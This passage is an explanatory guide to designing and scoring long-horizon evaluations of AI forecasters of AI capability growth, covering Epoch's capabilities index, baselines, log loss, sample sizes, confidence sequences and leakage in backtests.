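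By this measure, progress has already sped up once. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, when growth went from about 8 points a year to about 15. To test whether it is speeding up again, the evaluator could ask whether general AI capability, from September 2026 on, is growing faster than 14 points a year. It helps to name a rival rate, such as 20 points a year, because a forecaster who only expects "faster" growth can hardly be wrong.

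The answer also depends on the scale. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain at the time the index launched roughly matched a doubling of the length of task that AI systems could complete in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If that still holds, 14 points a year means that the length doubles about every four months. Progress measured in hours of work would then be accelerating, even though the index rises in a straight line.

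The index is also only a proxy for capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Epoch acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would raise the index faster than general ability. I'd therefore add a second stream, such as the share of those work tasks that the best model completes to the employee standard.

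### Fix the readings and the release that counts

A sensible observation stream would be the highest ECI score on the last day of each quarter. Fixed dates stop anyone from choosing a flattering date, such as the day after a record. The evaluation would also need to specify which version of the score counts, because ECI scores differ between versions.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the scores. If a model has capability *C* and a benchmark has difficulty *D*, the model's expected result on that benchmark is

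1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *α* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and an *α* of 0.08, a model at 140 should get 39% and a model at 150 should get 59%. Epoch estimates every *C*, *D* and *α* together, so one new model's results can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty. That changes the scores of other models that took the benchmark, even if nobody has retested them.

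Published scores have moved noticeably this year. The table compares June scores from the news site ProPakistani with Epoch's September data. It also compares scores from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* with those Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October.

| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 160 (June) | 161.7 (September data) |
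| Claude Fable 5 | 161 (June) | 162.5 (September data) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 (Lee) | 166 (23 October) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 (Lee) | 169 (23 October) |

The three-point rise for GPT-6 Astra equals 11 weeks of progress at a rate of 14 points a year. Epoch then changed its statistical method in November, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

The evaluator can avoid most of this problem by asking for the change in the frontier over the quarter and taking both the starting and final scores from the same file. An adjustment that raises every score equally then cancels out. The rules should set a date for downloading the file, perhaps ten days after the quarter ends, and the evaluator should keep a copy. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says it may revisit those values. If it changes them, the evaluator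 can convert new scores to the old scale by mapping the two models back to 130 and 150.

New index scores could also stop appearing. Epoch scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%, so a model that got above 90% on almost every benchmark would have no score until Epoch added harder tests. A ten-year study needs a named replacement for the index and a rule for when to switch.

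### Collect both kinds of forecast

Each quarter, the AI system gives one probability distribution for the frontier's change over the next quarter and another for its change over the next four quarters. It also updates its probability that the underlying growth rate is now 20 points a year rather than 14. People want to know the underlying growth rate, but the evaluator can score only the two forecasts of change.

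The standing forecast should agree with the others. Growth of 14 points a year is 3.5 points a quarter, and growth of 20 is 5. A system that considers the two rates equally likely should expect growth of 4.25 points next quarter. If it expects 5.5, the consistency checks described earlier would reveal the contradiction long before either rate proved right.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to study one fixed model or whichever model a company currently sells. Epoch's September data list 13 reasoning models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. A study of a fixed model will therefore end up describing something that nobody uses. Following the current model keeps the study relevant, but a change in the scores may then come from a new model rather than from a change in how well the old one forecasts. Both designs are reasonable.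 In either case, the evaluator should store the exact model version, prompt, tools and raw answers each quarter, because the company may withdraw the model before the results arrive.

### Choose baselines that are hard to beat

A good score means little without a simple forecast to compare it with. Three baselines suit the capabilities index, and they vary widely in difficulty.

The easiest baseline to beat is a forecast of no change. In Epoch's September data, the record was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June, so a no-change forecast would be 162.5. The record score rarely goes down, so almost any forecaster who expects some progress will do better.

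The trend is a much better baseline. Epoch published its 14-point trend line with a 90% interval for each week up to January 2027. Nobody can adjust those numbers afterwards, so evaluators can use them as a fixed forecast without having to make their own.

A crowd price is often the hardest baseline to beat. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is a prediction market on the year-end record. An undated snapshot shows an 18% chance of a score of 165–170, 28% for 170–175 and 26% for 175–180. The snapshot is probably from before November, when a model scored 174, because traders would be unlikely to have left 18% on a range below the existing record.

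The evaluator has to put the trend and the crowd's forecast in the same form to compare them. Epoch's trend line reaches 169.9 on 31 December, and a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 roughly matches its interval.

| Record on 31 December | Crowd's probability | Trend's probability | Crowd's log loss | Trend's log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170–175 | 28% | 44% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 175–180 | 26% | 4% | 1.3 | 3.1 |

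The record was 174 in mid-November, and which baseline looks better depends on whether it rises by one more point. Manifold's rules use Epoch's latest official scores at the end of the year, so a routine re-estimate could add that point without any new model.

### Fix the score, the weights and the end

Sequential log loss works for quantities as well as for yes-or-no events. If a forecaster gives a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the reading is *y*, the loss is

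ln(*σ*√(2π)) + (*y* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²)

The second term penalises misses, more heavily when the forecaster claimed to be precise. The first term penalises a forecaster who avoids that penalty by claiming to know very little.

The evaluator should choose the weights as carefully as the scoring formula. If one quarter has 40 questions about AI benchmarks and the next has five, a simple average over questions lets the first quarter dominate. The evaluator should instead average within each quarter and then weight the quarters equally. One-quarter and one-year forecasts should have separate totals, because a combined total would hide the difference when a system is good at one and poor at the other. A missing answer should get the trend forecast's score on that question, or a system could improve its average by refusing hard questions.

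The rules should also say when the study ends, because an evaluator who can stop whenever the results look good will eventually see good results by chance. The rules should either set a fixed end date or specify a statistical method that remains valid however often someone checks the results. Such a method also allows the study to stop early.

The evaluator has to publish all of this, along with the forecasts, before the first reading arrives. If publishing a forecast might influence events, the evaluator can instead publish a *hash*, a short code that a program computes from the forecast file. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has changed the forecast.

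### Scoring two forecasters on this autumn's readings

Consider two forecasters on 1 September 2026. The steady forecaster expects 14 points a year and the fast forecaster expects 20. Both start from Epoch's trend line, which stood at 165.2 that day, and both use a standard deviation of 3. They forecast the highest published score on 23 October and on 11 November, when Epoch's newsletters reported it. (These forecasters are invented and their numbers postdate the readings, so the example shows the arithmetic without testing anyone.)

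By 23 October, 52 days had passed, so the steady forecaster expected a rise of 14 × 52/365, or 2.0 points, and the fast one expected 2.8. The reading that day was 169. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174.

| Reading | Steady forecast | Fast forecast | Result | Steady log loss | Fast log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
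| 23 October | 167.2 | 168.1 | 169 | 2.20 | 2.06 |
| 11 November | 167.9 | 169.1 | 174 | 4.08 | 3.35 |

The fast forecaster leads by 0.14 nats on the first reading and 0.73 on the second. Neither forecaster did well in November. The no-change forecast with the same standard deviation would have lost 9.4 nats. Epoch's interval for a model released on 9 November ran from 164.4 to 173.9, so Claude Fable 5.2 was at the upper edge.

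If a system began with even odds on the two rates, the November lead makes the faster rate e^0.73, or 2.1, times as likely as the slower one, so the system should raise its forecast probability of faster growth from 50% to 68%. The calculation leaves out the October reading because both forecasts cover the same first 52 days, and counting those days twice would exaggerate the evidence.

Even 68% is too high, because the example breaks the single-file rule by starting the forecasts from the September data but taking the readings from later estimates. Suppose re-estimation added three points to both readings, as it did to GPT-6 Astra's score. On readings of 166 and 171, the steady forecaster would outscore the fast one by 0.17 nats on the first, and the fast one would lead by only 0.33 on the second. The standing forecast would then rise to only 58%.

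The assumed standard deviation matters just as much. When two forecasters share a standard deviation, the lead is inversely proportional to its square, so halving it to 1.5 would have multiplied the November lead by four. Real forecasters should state their own uncertainty, and the evaluator should check whether a result holds under other reasonable choices. The arithmetic supports Bogaart and colleagues' description of Fable's score as above the trend but "just one data point".

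After the October reading of 169, the steady forecaster's original distribution still gave a 64% chance of a lower figure in November, even though a record rarely goes down. A forecaster allowed to update would have corrected this, so the design collects new forecasts every quarter.

### How many readings a verdict takes

A lead is convincing when it is large compared with how much it varies between readings. The evaluator calculates the difference between the two losses for each reading, then the average *d* and standard deviation *s* of those differences. With *n* independent readings, the standard error of the average is *s*/√*n*.

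Epoch's September data allow a rough estimate of *s* for the quarterly design. From the end of September 2024 to the end of June 2026, the record rose by 6.0, 2.0, 2.9, 2.5, 5.1, 3.5 and 3.9 points in successive quarters, a standard deviation of about 1.5. Suppose the true rate is now 5 points a quarter, as the fast forecaster believes, and both forecasters state a standard deviation of 1.5. The fast forecaster's lead then averages 1.5²/(2 × 1.5²), or 0.5 nats a quarter, with a standard deviation of 1.

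The usual sample-size formula asks how many readings give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level:

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s*/*d*)² = (2.8 × 1/0.5)² ≈ 32

The study would take 32 quarters, or eight years. If the rival rate were 17 points a year instead of 20, the two forecasts would be half as far apart and the study would take four times as long.

More frequent readings wouldn't shorten the study. If monthly changes are independent, the average lead and its variance over a month are each a third of their quarterly values, so the formula gives 94 months, still about eight years. A stream on which the two beliefs disagree more sharply would shorten it, as would several streams that don't all respond to the same events.

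A narrower test can finish much sooner. In the betting game from earlier, the fast forecaster bets at the steady forecaster's odds and has to turn £1 into £20, the 5% threshold. If the fast forecaster is right, the money grows by 0.5 nats a quarter on average and reaches £20 in about seven quarters. This takes less time because the bet tests whether the steady forecaster's distributions are exactly right, whereas the eight-year calculation tests whether one forecaster is better on average. A steady forecaster with the right growth rate but too small a standard deviation could still lose the bet.

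### Why the count of forecasts overstates the evidence

Both calculations assume that each reading adds independent information, but most long-range forecasts overlap. Suppose a system makes a one-year forecast every quarter for three years. Each forecast shares three of its four quarters with the next, so an unexpected jump in one quarter affects four forecasts in a row. If the quarterly surprises are independent, the scores of neighbouring forecasts have a correlation of 0.75, those two quarters apart 0.5, and those three quarters apart 0.25. The 12 forecasts then contain about as much information as three or four independent ones.

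Shared shocks, such as the release of one strong new model, do similar damage across questions. If the score differences on 50 questions have a correlation of only 0.2 with one another, the effective number is

50 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 4.6

With that correlation, even a million questions would provide no more information than five independent ones. Averaging within each quarter before calculating *s* accounts for shocks that affect that quarter's questions together. Recalculating the lead without the most influential event also shows how much the lead depends on it. In the example, removing Claude Fable 5.2 reduces the fast forecaster's 0.87-nat lead by 0.73 nats.

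### Checking the results at any time

An evaluator running an eight-year study will want to look at the results before the end, but ordinary significance tests don't account for repeated looks. If the evaluator tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, two equally good forecasters have about a 19% chance of appearing significantly different at least once.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) solves the problem of checking results repeatedly with *confidence sequences*. A confidence sequence gives an interval after each reading, with a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average lead up to that point. The evaluator can look after each quarter and stop as soon as the interval excludes zero, while keeping the chance of a false result at or below 5%. The method doesn't assume that the forecasters' relative skill stays constant or that the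 data follow a particular model. But the interval describes only the expected lead over the readings so far, which may not continue.

Their main version is for scores with an upper and lower limit, such as the Brier score, and estimates the variance as readings arrive. A simpler version covers normally distributed score differences with a known standard deviation of 1, as in the example. After *n* readings, the interval extends either side of the average by

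(1/*n*) × √[(*n* + *ρ*) ln((*n* + *ρ*)/(0.0025*ρ*))]

The evaluator chooses *ρ* in advance to decide when the interval should be tightest. The table uses a *ρ* of 10.

| Quarters | Ordinary 95% interval, for one look only | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | ±0.69 | ±1.36 |
| 16 | ±0.49 | ±0.84 |
| 32 | ±0.35 | ±0.55 |
| 40 | ±0.31 | ±0.49 |

If the average lead stays at 0.5 nats, an ordinary interval excludes zero after 16 quarters. The confidence sequence, which lets the evaluator check the results as often as they like, takes about 39. An evaluator who gets only one reading a quarter may therefore do better to announce a single date for the verdict. The confidence sequence's wider interval matters much less with a hundred independent readings a month.

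Confidence sequences don't solve the problem of overlapping horizons. If a system issues one-year forecasts every quarter, the March forecast hasn't resolved when the June one is issued, so the score differences no longer arrive one at a time. The evaluator can split the forecasts into four sets, one for each issue month, so that forecasts within a set don't overlap. Each set then has its own confidence sequence, and the evaluator has to correct for using four of them.

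### Backtests as the quick alternative

A backtest avoids most of the wait, so developers rely on it heavily. But the model may have access to the answer. Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe three ways this happens in their paper on pitfalls.

A backtest can leak outcomes to the model in three ways. First, the selection of questions can reveal the answer. If a backtest run in 2026 includes only resolved questions, a question about whether a Moon landing will happen before 2030 must have resolved Yes, because it could not resolve No until 2030. Second, search results can leak later information, because a page with an old date may contain later edits, and search engines rank old pages partly by what later turned out to matter. Third, the model may have learned the outcome in training, because a company's stated training cutoff may be only approximate.

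Later information can also leak into a backtest when a publisher re-estimates its index. If an evaluator asks a model to forecast the June 2026 frontier and supplies earlier scores from Epoch's September file, those scores already reflect benchmark results from the summer. The backtest should use the file as it stood on the forecast date, which is another reason to keep copies.

Three research groups built environments in 2026 that restrict what a forecaster can see. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays Polymarket questions against a frozen archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. The archive's software checks every document's creation time, so an agent can't read anything created after the forecast date. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models tested. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, from 0.234 to 0.179.

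The choice of questions makes these gains hard to generalise. The researchers kept only markets for which a language model found strong evidence in the archive, and that model had access to the outcome when it judged the evidence. This may have favoured questions where Reddit posts suggested the correct outcome. The researchers also selected a nearly even split of 106 Yes and 110 No outcomes, although 83% of the markets in the original pool resolved No. A forecaster who used sensible base rates would do worse on this set than in practice. In the main test, the forecast date was the day before each market closed, so the results provide little evidence about long horizons.

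Because an archive contains only what somebody collected, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines one with live web search in an environment called FABench. The archive holds about 20 million news pages that a crawler had captured before 1 July 2026, the forecast date. For pages from the live web, a language model that is given neither the question nor the answer judges whether the text was public by that date. A reviewer given the answer can bias the evidence. An earlier system whose filter was given the answers withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because the forecast had proved correct.

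The FABench reviewer withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. When the researchers repeated 3,087 of the reviews with more reasoning effort, they found 14 pages, or about 0.5%, that had passed but contained later information. At that rate, if leaks were independent, an agent that saw 20 approved pages for each question would see at least one leak on about 10% of questions.

FABench's 287 questions cover topics such as company earnings, elections and economic statistics. Retrieval improved the scores of all eight models, and the best agents reached Brier scores of about 0.18. On the 54 questions with a Polymarket price, the leading agents matched the market. Without tools, the best model scored about 0.20, not far below the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast, so the models probably hadn't memorised many outcomes. The amount of research seemed to matter more than prior knowledge. The number of pages a model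 read had a rank correlation of 0.83 with its gain from retrieval, although this is based on only eight models.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the environment closest to a long-horizon study, because it asks the same question on several dates. At each date, an agent can search a collection of 18.8 million news articles, but sees only those dated up to that point, and then makes a new forecast. The researchers tested 12 models on 230 events. With search tools, the average Brier score (on the 0-to-2 scale) fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without tools, it stayed flat, which suggests that the improvement came from new evidence.

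Giving the agents a notebook to carry their reasoning from one date to the next cut the typical cost of research by 24% but improved the forecasts of only 6 of the 12 models. An evaluator therefore can't assume that notes from earlier quarters will improve a forecast that an AI system maintains for years.

No model in Forecast-Dojo beat the market, which scored 0.498 against the best model's 0.546 (lower is better). The gap may be larger than it appears, because the researchers removed events where the market price already implied near certainty in the correct answer, which probably made the market look worse than it was. Forecast-Dojo's article dates are also less reliable than FABench's. The software usually takes an article's date from the publisher's label, so a page edited after that date could be included.

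FABench found parity with the market and Forecast-Dojo found a gap, but the two used different models, questions and sources, so the difference is not evidence of progress.

None of these backtests covers a long horizon. FABench's questions resolved within about five months, and Forecast-Dojo's evaluation events opened and closed within a three-month period. The horizons are short because a model trained on text up to early 2026 can be tested on unseen questions only about the months since. Some researchers instead train models from scratch on text from before a chosen date, which would in principle allow a ten-year backtest. Such a model would have much less text to learn from, so its results might not apply to the systems people use. For now, a backtest is a good way to compare prompts and tools in a week and to discard weak systems before the slow study begins.

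### Common faults and their remedies

| Fault | Sign that reveals it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher re-estimates past readings | Scores change for models that nobody has retested | Take the start and end of each change from one file, and keep every file |
| The index drifts away from the hidden quantity | The index rises but results on real work don't | Add a second stream of a different kind |
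| The lead depends on assumed uncertainty | Another reasonable standard deviation changes the verdict | Have forecasters state their own, and report the range of results |
| Horizons overlap | Consecutive forecasts miss in the same direction by similar amounts | Split the forecasts into sets that don't overlap |
| One shock affects many questions | The lead nearly vanishes without a single event | Average within each quarter and count quarters, not questions |
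| Someone checks repeatedly and stops at a good moment | The result is significant at one check and not at the next | Use a confidence sequence or a single announced date |
| The system copies a crowd price | Its forecasts match the price almost exactly | Hide market pages, and score the improvement over the price |
| The model remembers the outcome | It does well without tools on events before its release, and worse on later ones | Use events from well after the training cutoff |
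| Search reveals the outcome | The research log contains text from after the forecast date | Use an archive with capture dates, and audit a sample of pages |
| The evaluator chose questions with the outcome known | The share of Yes answers differs from that in the original pool | Choose questions by a rule that uses only earlier information |
| A system skips hard questions | Systems have answered different numbers of questions | Give each missing answer the baseline's score |
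| The standing forecast is unconnected to the scored ones | It implies a different forecast for the next reading | Derive both from one stated model, and run consistency checks |
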